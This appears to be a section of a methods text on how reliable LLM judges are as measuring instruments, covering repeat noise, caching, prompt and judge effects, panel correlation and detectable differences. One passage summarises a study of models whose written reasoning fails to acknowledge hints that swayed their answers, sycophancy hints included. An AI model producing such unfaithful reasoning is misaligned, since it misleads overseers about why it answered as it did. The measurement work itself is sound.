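Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, give the most detailed account of a judge failing as an instrument. They wanted to know whether a judge could predict from a partly finished solution whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered gates, which were requirements the judge had to meet before they would use its readings. The judge failed, so they published an audit of the failure instead of answering their original question.

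In the first campaign, GPT-4o-mini wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic tasks. The judge, Qwen 3.7 Plus at temperature zero, received a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the steps. Zhu and Zhang calculated the judge's probability that the answer was correct from the probabilities it gave to two labels, A and B.

In an earlier version of this setup, each label had a fixed meaning. Swapping the meanings on repeat readings tended to reverse the order of the four solutions, so the judge's preference for a label affected the results as much as the solutions did. Zhu and Zhang therefore asked each question twice, once with the meanings swapped, and averaged the answers.

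The new version repeated a tenth of its readings in the same session. The gate required that the probabilities typically change by no more than 0.03, and the median change was 0.007. It also required the judge to rank the four solutions to a task in nearly the same order both times, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.400, and 29 of the 31 usable groups fell below 0.90.

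The second campaign used a different format, in which the judge ranked ten solutions in a single reply. At least 24 hours after the first readings, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte. The judge returned the same ranking for 78% of them, below the 99% required to pass the gate.

The technical checks found no problems in either campaign. Every request got a reply, every reply in the second campaign had the right format, and the model name and other recorded details stayed the same. The two campaigns included 52,988 request attempts in total, but that number is a poor guide to the precision of the two results, which come from 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

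### How scores can repeat while rankings collapse

A judge can repeat its probabilities to within 0.007 and still fail to repeat its rankings. An invented example with four solutions shows how this happens.

| Solution | First probability | First rank | Second probability | Second rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.981 | 4 | 0.987 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.984 | 3 | 0.982 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.986 | 2 | 0.989 | 1 |
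| 4 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.985 | 3 |

No probability changes by more than 0.006, but the rank correlation is exactly zero. The four solutions' probabilities are within 0.009 of each other, so changes of a few thousandths can change their order.

The real gaps were much smaller. The four probabilities for a task typically spanned about 0.011, and the median smallest gap between neighbouring probabilities was 0.0000000003. The typical repeat noise was about 20 million times that median. In 12 of the 32 groups, at least two solutions had exactly the same probability.

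Zhu and Zhang attribute this to their tasks being too easy. About 78% of the solutions were correct, and only 16% of the tasks had both correct and incorrect solutions. When all four solutions to a task are correct, they have no true order for a judge to recover. The rank correlation was highest, at 0.77, when the judge was given half of each solution. It was zero when the judge was given only a quarter, before the solutions had diverged, and also zero when the judge was given the final answers.

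The judge did better when the solutions really differed in quality. In a follow-up, Zhu and Zhang built sets containing one correct solution and nine with a deliberate error of known size. The judge ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error. The type of error explained most of that variation, and within most types, larger errors were no easier to detect. The judge's rankings could therefore often reveal an error but didn't measure its size.

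Requiring an exact match between rankings of ten solutions makes small changes look large, because a single swap counts as a failure. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed from the original by a single swap of adjacent solutions. The judge's first choice was the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and 98.6% of pairwise comparisons agreed. Zhu and Zhang still count the test as a failure, because their rules did not allow switching afterwards to a measure that gave a better result. A team that will only use the top choice could reasonably require only that choice to match, as long as it sets this requirement before seeing the data.

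Zhu and Zhang argue that both gates were unreachable from the start because they had set the thresholds without first measuring the noise or the gaps. For the first gate, they simulated the study with up to 500 readings at every point, which would have needed 748,000 calls. None of the 500 simulated runs passed, and the median correlation rose only to 0.57. Averaging shrinks the noise, but it can't put tied solutions in order. This argument applies to these particular solutions, and a threshold of 0.90 might be realistic for a set with larger differences. The case against the second gate is more general. In later tests, the judge couldn't reach 99% agreement even within a single day, and the pilot that showed this cost about 3 yuan.

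### Same day, next day and other providers

Zhu and Zhang at first attributed the 78% result to overnight drift. They then sent the same 100 requests in five sessions a day, at least two hours apart, on two days. The median share of requests ranked identically was 80.5% between two sessions on the same day and 80.0% between two sessions on different days. They had decided beforehand to count a difference of less than three percentage points as no day effect. The original 78% therefore reflected ordinary repeat noise, with no measurable effect from waiting overnight.

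In a second round over five days in August 2026, agreement was 81.5% within a day and 81.0% between days. Same-day agreement ranged from 78.0% on the worst day to 82.5% on the best two, a wider spread than the three-point margin, and nothing in the recorded data would have identified the worst day in advance. The amount of noise can evidently change even when the readings show no overall shift. All these tests used one dated version of the model over a short period, so we can't infer from them how a new version would behave.

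*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same subtraction to study a deliberate change. It measures how often a safety judge changes its verdict when researchers reword its policy, then subtracts how often the verdict changes without any rewording. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording on this measure. Its chance-corrected agreement between the two wordings was only moderate, but most of the disagreement was noise that also appeared when the wording stayed the same.

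Zhu and Zhang also sent their 100 requests to models from four providers, and later to a model on their own server. The table gives the median share of requests that received the same ranking in two sessions on the same day or, for the model on their own server, in two passes.

| Judge and conditions | Identical rankings |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, shared service | 87.9% |
| GPT-4.1, shared service | 85.0% |
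| Qwen 3.7 Plus, shared service | 77.5% |
| Mistral Small, shared service | 74.0% |
| Open-weight model, own server, quiet | 98.7% |
| Open-weight model, own server, busy | 89.3% |

None of the four services came close to 99%, and none was noticeably worse across days than within a single day. The differences between the services could come from the models as much as from the companies' servers.

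Some providers return a "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind a reply. These codes didn't help predict whether replies would agree. OpenAI's service returned 19 different codes in one day, and replies with matching codes agreed slightly less often than replies with different ones. DeepSeek returned the same code every time, but 12% of its rankings changed. Mistral and Qwen returned no code at all.

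The test on the private server comes closest to isolating a cause. The software was in a mode meant to make results independent of batch size. With no other traffic, two passes disagreed on 1.28% of the rankings. With eight other streams of requests running at the same time, they disagreed on 10.75%, about 8.4 times as many. These figures exclude replies in the wrong format. Counting those replies as disagreements raises the rates to 7.2% on the quiet server and 17.0% on the busy one.

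Heavy load was therefore enough to make a private judge about as unrepeatable as a commercial one, even with software designed to prevent this. The result comes from one model on one kind of hardware, and it doesn't prove that load causes the noise on commercial services. Repeatability is best measured under the load the grader will face in use, because a test on an idle server may make the grader look much more repeatable than it will be.

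Anand's evidence about averages is more reassuring. One judge was the same model reached through two different providers. The two routes treated the evaluated systems slightly differently, but the variance was only 1.4% to 5.0% of what different current models produced. This is compatible with Zhu and Zhang's results because they required every position in a ranking to match, while Anand averaged scores over many items, which largely cancels out small random changes.

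### A grader at temperature zero

Temperature zero is a natural choice for a grader because it reduces repeat noise, but a deterministic grader, like the invented Grader B, makes the same mistake every time it reads the same output. In the tests of DeepSeek's service, for example, the model answered one request with an identical, wrongly formatted ranking in all ten sessions over two days, so repeating the request did not produce a usable answer.

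Low temperature can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a judge calls a response unsafe in 45% of runs at normal temperature but answers "safe" every time at temperature zero. Ten repeats at temperature zero would then make a borderline case look settled.

In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three LLM judges choose the best of five answers to reasoning questions, and repeated this 100 times, changing only the random seed. Agreement between the three judges, calculated separately for each round, ranged from 0.167 to 1.00, though these extremes were unusual and half of the values lay between 0.395 and 0.469. A researcher who had fixed the seed would have got just one of these values, and the same one on every rerun, a problem the paper calls "fixed randomness".

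Fixing the seed moves the random error from the repeat variance into the interaction between response and judge, but doesn't remove it. In the worked example with three judges, the repeat variance V(E) was 0.15 and the interaction variance V(RJ) was 0.25. If each judge replays a single random draw for each response, the estimates will be zero for V(E) and about 0.40 for V(RJ). The measurement variance of one reading is still 0.45. Averaging three fresh readings from one judge would have reduced it to 0.35, but averaging three replayed readings leaves it at 0.45.

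It may therefore be better to let a judge's answers vary and take a vote among them. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the two approaches on SummaC using a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | One run with sampling | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
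| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that switching off sampling harms accuracy, but the loss compared with a single sampled run is at most 0.7 points, which is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The evidence that voting helps is clearer, since for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 the majority verdict of three runs was more accurate than the best single run.

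A likely explanation is that the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable verdict. For example, a judge's most likely opening sentence, with a probability of 40%, might lead it to answer "safe", while all its other openings lead to "unsafe". At temperature zero it would always answer "safe". With sampling it would answer "unsafe" 60% of the time, and a majority vote over enough runs would nearly always return "unsafe". Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes in most of its runs.

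### A gateway that returns old answers

The gateway in Anand's study returned stored replies, which also made the repeat noise look like zero. You can't tell from the scores alone whether this fault is present or the judge is deterministic, because the repeated scores are identical in both cases.

With several judges, the variance analysis gives the same result as it does with a fixed seed and counts the repeat error as part of the interaction. An analyst would conclude that repeats are useless for this judge, although fresh repeats might have helped. With only one judge, the analysis can't estimate a separate interaction, so it counts the error as a real difference between responses, and the judge appears to have a reliability of exactly 1.

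This fault involves response caching, where the service stores the finished reply. Many providers also offer prompt caching, which stores some of the work of reading a long prompt, but the model still generates a new reply each time. Prompt caching makes repeats cheaper and is no reason to reject them.

The surest protection against cached replies is to turn response caching off and log each reply's identifier, which should never be the same for two separate readings. Saving the judge's full text also helps, because two runs at normal temperature may well give the same score but are very unlikely to justify it with the same 200 words. Adding a unique string to each request would usually get past a cache, but the requests would no longer be identical, and the string might affect the verdict.

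A cache can spoil a stability test as well. Teams usually check for drift by sending the judge the same reference responses every few weeks. If the cache still holds the replies from an earlier check, it will return those verdicts, and the new check will show no drift even if the provider has since replaced the model.

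## Reproducibility: changing the judge, the prompt or the rubric

Reproducibility is how closely readings of the same output agree when something about the grader changes. A factory can test it by having a second inspector measure the same part. A study of an LLM grader can change the judge model, the wording of its prompt, the rubric, or the answer format, such as a rating, a yes-or-no verdict or a choice between two outputs.

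Changing the judge, the prompt or the rubric can make the grader harsher on every response, which is the judge effect J in the gauge-study model. It can also change how the grader grades particular responses, which is the interaction RJ. A harsher grader raises the measured rate of harmful responses, but an interaction can leave that rate unchanged.

### Same overall rate, different responses

Suppose two judges each flag 5 of 100 responses as harmful. They might have flagged the same five or ten different ones. The reported rate is 5% either way, but if the judges flagged different responses, a team that blocks flagged responses would block different ones depending on which judge it used.

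In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders 1,040 responses that two Llama models had written under an automated jailbreak attack. One of the researchers also labelled every response and counted 48 (4.6%) as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 (5.6%). The rates differ by about one percentage point, but only 13 responses were on both lists.

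All eight graders agreed on 928 of the responses, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. The 89% agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how often graders agree on successful attacks, the responses a safety team most wants to find.

The disagreement also affected which model looked safer. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark put the attack's success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, and the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's classifier flagged 32 apparent refusals by Llama 3, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The other six graders put the two models within a point of each other, so most choices of grader would not have distorted the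 comparison much.

### How large the interaction can be

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, splits the variance of safety verdicts into its sources. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified 141 AILuminate items as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified each item eight times under every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 verdicts.

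The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%. When Messing dropped each judge in turn, the interaction still accounted for 33% to 45% of the variance, so no single judge was responsible. The table gives the full split under two statistical models. The table's first figure is 44.2% rather than 43.9% because its total excludes the fixed effects.

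| Source of variance | Linear model | Logit model |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge interaction | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Repeats and everything left over | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Item-by-prompt interaction | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Other sources | 1.2% | 1.2% |

In the linear model, only about 22% of the variance comes from differences between items that the judges agree on, so a single verdict has a reliability of about 0.22, far below the 0.85 in the invented example.

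Messing projects that using one judge instead of three would raise the variance of the overall safety rate by 55%, while doubling the number of items would lower it by 17.8%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would halve the standard error but require nine times as many calls. The full experiment, with 120 times as many calls, would reduce the standard error by only another 3%.

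The linear model treats a verdict as the number 0 or 1. A logit model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two verdicts' probabilities. Log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 94% to 99% increases the log-odds by 1.84, while a rise from 50% to 55% increases them by only 0.20. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so switching to log-odds makes the disagreements look much larger.

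The interaction is the largest component in both models, but the 87% is easy to overinterpret. A logit model sets the repeat variance at 3.29. If that is 1.8% of the total, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 12.6, which corresponds to odds of roughly 300,000 to 1. Estimates this extreme are typical when a judge gives an item the same verdict on every run, because the data then put no upper limit on the odds. The 87% is good evidence that the judges disagree consistently, but it doesn't mean that they disagree twice as much as the 44% suggests.

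Using stronger judges did not remove the interaction. In a smaller follow-up with 24 items, it made up 60.6% of the variance for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 28.3% for three open-weight judges. For the original three judges, it made up 23.8% on these 24 items and 43.9% on the full set, so the percentages depend heavily on which items a study includes.

The main experiment has few unsafe items. Messing attributes the result to the 6% of cases on which the judges disagreed, only eight or nine items. The prompt variants were also very similar because a model wrote them as rephrasings of one instruction, so the 4% is a lower bound. The analysis also does not account for the possibility that a judge favours a particular model's answers, as Grader C did.

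Messing compared LLM judges with people on a different task. Nine human coders judged which country each of 50 responses about state institutions favoured, and three LLM judges did the same under 45 combinations of judge, prompt and temperature. The combinations matched the human majority 77.7% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement and outperformed 73% of the individual combinations. The gain is modest and the best combinations did better, but a team without human labels couldn't have identified them.

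The more an item's verdicts varied across combinations, the less often they matched the human majority (a correlation of −0.68). A team could therefore send items to human reviewers when its judges disagree on them.

### Rewording the prompt

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) reports an effect of prompt wording that seems to contradict Messing's 4%. Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each one to judge six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Differences in surface wording alone moved that share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

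Messing's and Zhang's results are closer than they look, because Messing reports shares of the variance in single verdicts and Zhang reports changes in an average. DeepSeek V3's 12 rates have a variance of about 0.008, while a single yes-or-no verdict with an average rate of 26% has a variance of 0.19. The prompt therefore also accounts for only about 4% of the variance in verdicts on this model in Zhang's data, although it moves the rate by 24 points.

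Messing and Zhang still found different kinds of prompt effect. Most of Messing's 4% is an interaction between prompts and items, which shrinks when scores are averaged over many items. Zhang's prompts made the judge harsher or more lenient overall, and adding items can't reduce that shift.

Much of Zhang's effect comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test. The harmful rate for these requests moved by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that agreement between judges depends on the subject. Each of its LLM judges called fewer than 10% of the queries about violence safe. In a second category, most judges called most queries safe, but Gemma 3 27B was an outlier.

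DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, so rewording the prompt didn't hide the clearest difference between models. But models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed places in the ranking.

Zhang's comparison of judge models is harder to interpret because it can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of its prompt. GLM-5 gave the highest harmful rates of the three judges, but it was also the only one using the third wording of each prompt, and those wordings had made Sonnet harsher.

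### Changing the answer format

Messing also compared two formats for judging political responses, with 54,000 calls for each. In one, the judges rated how conservative a response was on a scale of 1 to 5, and in the other they chose between two responses.

| Source of variance | Rating from 1 to 5 | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Items within a category | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 12.8% | 29.7% |
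| Judge | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Repeats and everything left over | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Unlike a rating, a forced choice can't record that two responses are nearly equal, so a slight difference between judges or runs can reverse the verdict. Using one judge instead of three would raise the variance by 23.1% for ratings and by 101% for forced choices. The two set-ups also asked their questions differently, so the contrast isn't due to the format alone.

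Ratings are not always better than paired choices. In Messing's simulations, the two formats recovered the true order of the items about equally well when judges used the scale well. Paired choices did better when judges bunched their ratings in the middle or used the scale in different ways.

Turning a rating into a verdict also requires choosing a cut-off. Wan and colleagues applied two cut-offs to the same set of ratings from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successful attacks gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

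### Changing what counts: faithful reasoning

Graders can also disagree because they define the same term differently. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning it acknowledges what influenced the answer. Each question included a hint, such as a professor's suggestion of a wrong answer. Young collected 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to the hinted answer, and applied three classifiers to the same reasoning.

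- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found 74.4% faithful.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three LLM judges on the cases it missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The second figure could only be equal to or higher than the first, because the LLM judges could add cases but not remove any.

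Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and concludes that B is right. The pattern search counts this as faithful because the reasoning mentions the hint. Sonnet tends to count it as unfaithful because the reasoning presents the answer as independent of the hint. Both readings are defensible, and Young had no human labels with which to choose between them.

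For sycophancy hints, the combined method judged 97.3% of cases faithful, while Sonnet judged 53.9% faithful. In 883 of the 885 cases where they disagreed, the combined method judged the case faithful and Sonnet did not.

For hints about how a grader would mark the answer, the two methods' rates were only 2.9 points apart, at 80.6% and 77.7%. But the methods disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases, or 19%. The method with the higher rate accepted 313 cases that the other rejected, and rejected 230 that the other accepted, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals.

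Changing the classifier affected some models more than others. Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place under the combined method to seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. More cases wouldn't settle which ranking is right, because the classifiers measure different things. A published faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the paper also reports the classifier and its instructions.

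### Replacing the judge with a newer one

A team may change its judge simply because a newer model is available. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested two kinds of upgrade on four sets of human-labelled judgments. One increased the size of the Qwen3 judge from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other went through four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

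Only two of 18 single-step upgrades of the judge model gave an improvement that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were upgrades from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter model. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, this upgrade raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%.

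No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on a sample from Chatbot Arena, so a general ranking of models is a poor guide to which judge suits a task. Two equally accurate judges can be wrong about different responses, so they aren't interchangeable. When a team replaces its judge, it should have the old and new judges score the same outputs before it compares new results with old ones.

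### A random sample or a fixed choice?

Zhu and colleagues treat their five judges as fixed, but *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* treats its raters as a random sample from a larger universe of raters. Messing treats a judge's overall harshness as fixed and how that harshness varies from item to item as random.

Treating judges as a random sample makes sense when conclusions should hold beyond the panel, but in practice nobody draws judges at random. The essay study used seven AI raters, four from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic, so they may represent the wider population of AI raters poorly.

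If the judges are fixed, a team can estimate each one's leniency and correct for it. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, does this for five judges. Their leniency differed by up to 1.10 log-odds units, about a third of the range in ability among the models tested. Without the correction, a model re-scored by a more lenient judge would appear to have improved. Any new judge would need its own calibration.

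Whether to treat differences between judges as noise depends on the claim. Messing gives the example of a safety team that deploys GPT-5.4 and needs to know how that model behaves. For this team, other judges' scores aren't a source of noise.

If a team always uses the same judge, that judge's difference from the others is bias, like Grader B's constant error. Suppose it flags three percentage points more responses than the others. The team can still compare its own reports if the excess is the same for every model, but a comparison with another team's figure will be off by three points. If the team picked a judge at random each month, the differences between judges would be noise, because they would make its results vary from month to month.

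Messing's 55% covers only the judge's reactions to individual items, which average out as the number of items grows. It excludes the judge's constant harshness, which Messing treats as fixed and which does not average out.

### Taking turns

A team that wants a panel's average opinion could have every judge score every answer, but with five judges that requires five times as many judgments as using one judge. CyclicJudge, the method of Zhu and colleagues, has the judges take turns. The team shuffles the questions, gives the first answer to judge 1, the second to judge 2 and so on, then starts again at judge 1. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge scores 16 answers. Because the judges score equal numbers of answers, their offsets cancel in the final score.

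The variance estimates for GPT-5.2's answers on MT-Bench show how much this helps. Each design in the table uses 80 answers and 80 judge calls.

| Design | Variance of the average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen judge scores everything | 0.355 | 0.60 |
| A new random judge for each answer | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| Judges take turns | 0.016 | 0.13 |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one judge. Having the judges take turns adds a smaller gain because it guarantees that each judge is used equally often. Even with 50 calls per question, a single judge's top model differed from the panel's about half the time, compared with 0.2% of the time when the judges took turns.

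The benefit of using several judges depends on the benchmark. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, a single judge chose a different top model from the panel in about 20% of draws, while all three multi-judge designs always chose the same one with five calls per question. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but among the harshest on MindEval, so a team can't reuse a leniency correction from one benchmark on another.

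Having judges take turns cancels each judge's average offset for a model. Each judge's deviations on particular answers remain as noise, which shrinks only with more calls. Any bias the whole panel shares also remains.

### Why nine judges are not nine votes

Shared errors limit every panel. If n judges have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of one judge. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

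**effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

With ρ = 0, nine judges count as nine. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

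The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A team without reference answers wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel can still protect the team from choosing a bad one.

A gauge study detects only disagreement, so it misses errors that judges share. Its projections show how closely a panel's average would match the average of a much larger group of similar judges. Measuring how correlated the judges' errors are requires reference labels.

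| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models, main dataset | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general preferences | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three models, safety preferences | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

The last three rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). On general preferences, the three frontier judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors were often the same.

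Mistaken reference labels may explain part of this. When a label is wrong, three judges that all give the right answer count as making the same error. If 3% of the labels were wrong, three judges that each erred independently 5% of the time would appear to have errors correlated at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for the open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, which makes their correlation much less sensitive to bad labels than that of the frontier judges.

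Ignoring the correlation between votes on the same pair of responses can make a difference look significant when it isn't. Ten judges who each vote on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. In one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant result in 79% of samples when they treated the votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

Asking the same judge again adds even less. Yang and colleagues found that each Qwen3 judge's errors on LLMBar were highly correlated across repeated votes, at 0.94 to 0.97. Taking five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

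The evidence is mixed on whether judges from different model families are less correlated than judges from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

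Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the general preference pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, but not how often each judge is wrong. A team choosing a panel should therefore check both on a sample of labelled responses.

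## Resolution: the smallest difference a grader can detect

JCGM's *[VIM3] 4.14 resolution*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, defines resolution as the smallest change in a quantity that causes a perceptible change in the reading, and notes that it can depend on noise. IUPAC's *measurement resolution* (2025), written by chemists for air-quality readings, gives a definition closer to what evaluators need, the difference above which someone can tell two values apart with 95% probability.

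A grader may score too coarsely to show a difference between two responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could score responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers, and it gave two responses the same score 67% of the time.

Noise can also hide a difference. With the repeat noise in Yagubyan's data, two single scores, each out of 10, must differ by about 1.7 points before noise is an unlikely explanation, so a response that scores 9 may be no better than one that scores 8.

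Averaging over many responses reduces both problems, because an average can fall between the steps of the scale and random errors partly cancel. But the average measures the evaluated model rather than a single response, and a different kind of error then limits the smallest difference the grader can detect.

### Comparing two models

Suppose two models answer the same questions and the same judges score the answers. A hard question or a harsh judge lowers both models' scores, so only errors specific to one model affect the gap. In shorter notation, with M for model, I for item and J for judge, and with i items, j judges and r repeats, Anand's formula for the error variance of one model's average is:

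**error variance = V(MI)/i + V(MJ)/j + V(MIJ)/(ij) + V(E)/(ijr)**

V(MJ), the interaction between model and judge, matters most here. One judge may favor a particular model's answers more than other judges do, whatever the question.

The minimum detectable difference follows from this:

**minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)**

The formula includes the 2 because both models' averages contain error, and the 1.96 because a normally distributed error stays within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time. If two models are equally good, the measured gap between them will exceed the formula's value only 5% of the time.

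If the true gap equals the minimum detectable difference, random error will push the measured gap below it about half the time, and the gap will go undetected. To have an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 1.43 times the minimum detectable difference.

### The single-judge ceiling

With one judge and one run, j and r are both 1, and the error variance becomes:

**V(MJ) + [V(MI) + V(MIJ) + V(E)]/i**

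As the number of items grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and only V(MJ) is left. Reliability, the share of variance that comes from real differences between models, then approaches a fixed limit:

**highest possible reliability with one judge = V(M) / (V(M) + V(MJ))**

V(M) is the variance between models. The smallest detectable difference also has a limit, 1.96 × √(2 × V(MJ)). More repeats don't change either limit, because they reduce only V(E), which is already zero at the limit.

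For example, suppose a judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, and one model uses them in every answer. Increasing the number of questions from a hundred to ten thousand gives a much more precise estimate of that model's score with this judge, but the advantage from the bullet points stays the same. The interaction between judges and single items in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by contrast, averages out as the number of items grows.

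The table uses invented components: 0.06 for V(M), 0.30 for V(MI), 0.02 for V(MJ), 0.20 for V(MIJ) and 0.10 for V(E).

| Design, one run each | Error variance | Detectable difference | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 30 items | 0.040 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| One judge, 120 items | 0.025 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| One judge, 1,000 items | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| One judge, unlimited items | 0.020 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
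| Two judges, 30 items | 0.025 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Four judges, 30 items | 0.018 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

Two judges with 30 items can detect as small a difference as one judge with 120, using half as many calls. Four judges with 30 items can detect a smaller difference than one judge could with any number of items, even though V(MJ) is the smallest of the five variance components.

### Anand's measurements

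The algebra holds for any grader, but the ceiling's value has to come from data. Anand's nine judges scored the 42 systems three times each on a single rubric from 0 to 5. The questions came from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard (a benchmark of difficult user requests) and a set that Anand screened by running a trial with a separate judge and keeping the questions on which systems' scores differed most.

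The detectable differences below are for 30 items, one judge and one run, and use the variance components from all nine judges. The last two columns give the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items and three repeats.

| Questions | Detectable difference | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, nine-judge data | Judges needed, six-judge data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
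| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened set | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The six judges are current models. The other three are a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through a different provider. Anand included these three to learn about judges, not because anyone would choose them, and treats the six-judge results as the main ones. With the six judges, three of the four ceilings are above 0.8, a common standard for reliability. A ceiling therefore depends on both the benchmark and the group of judges, and a reliability figure means little unless the paper identifies the judges it covers.

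With each set at its usual size, the smallest detectable difference ranges from 0.41 points for AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 items, to 1.24 for the screened set. For MT-Bench, it falls only from 0.63 with 30 items to 0.54 with the usual 80.

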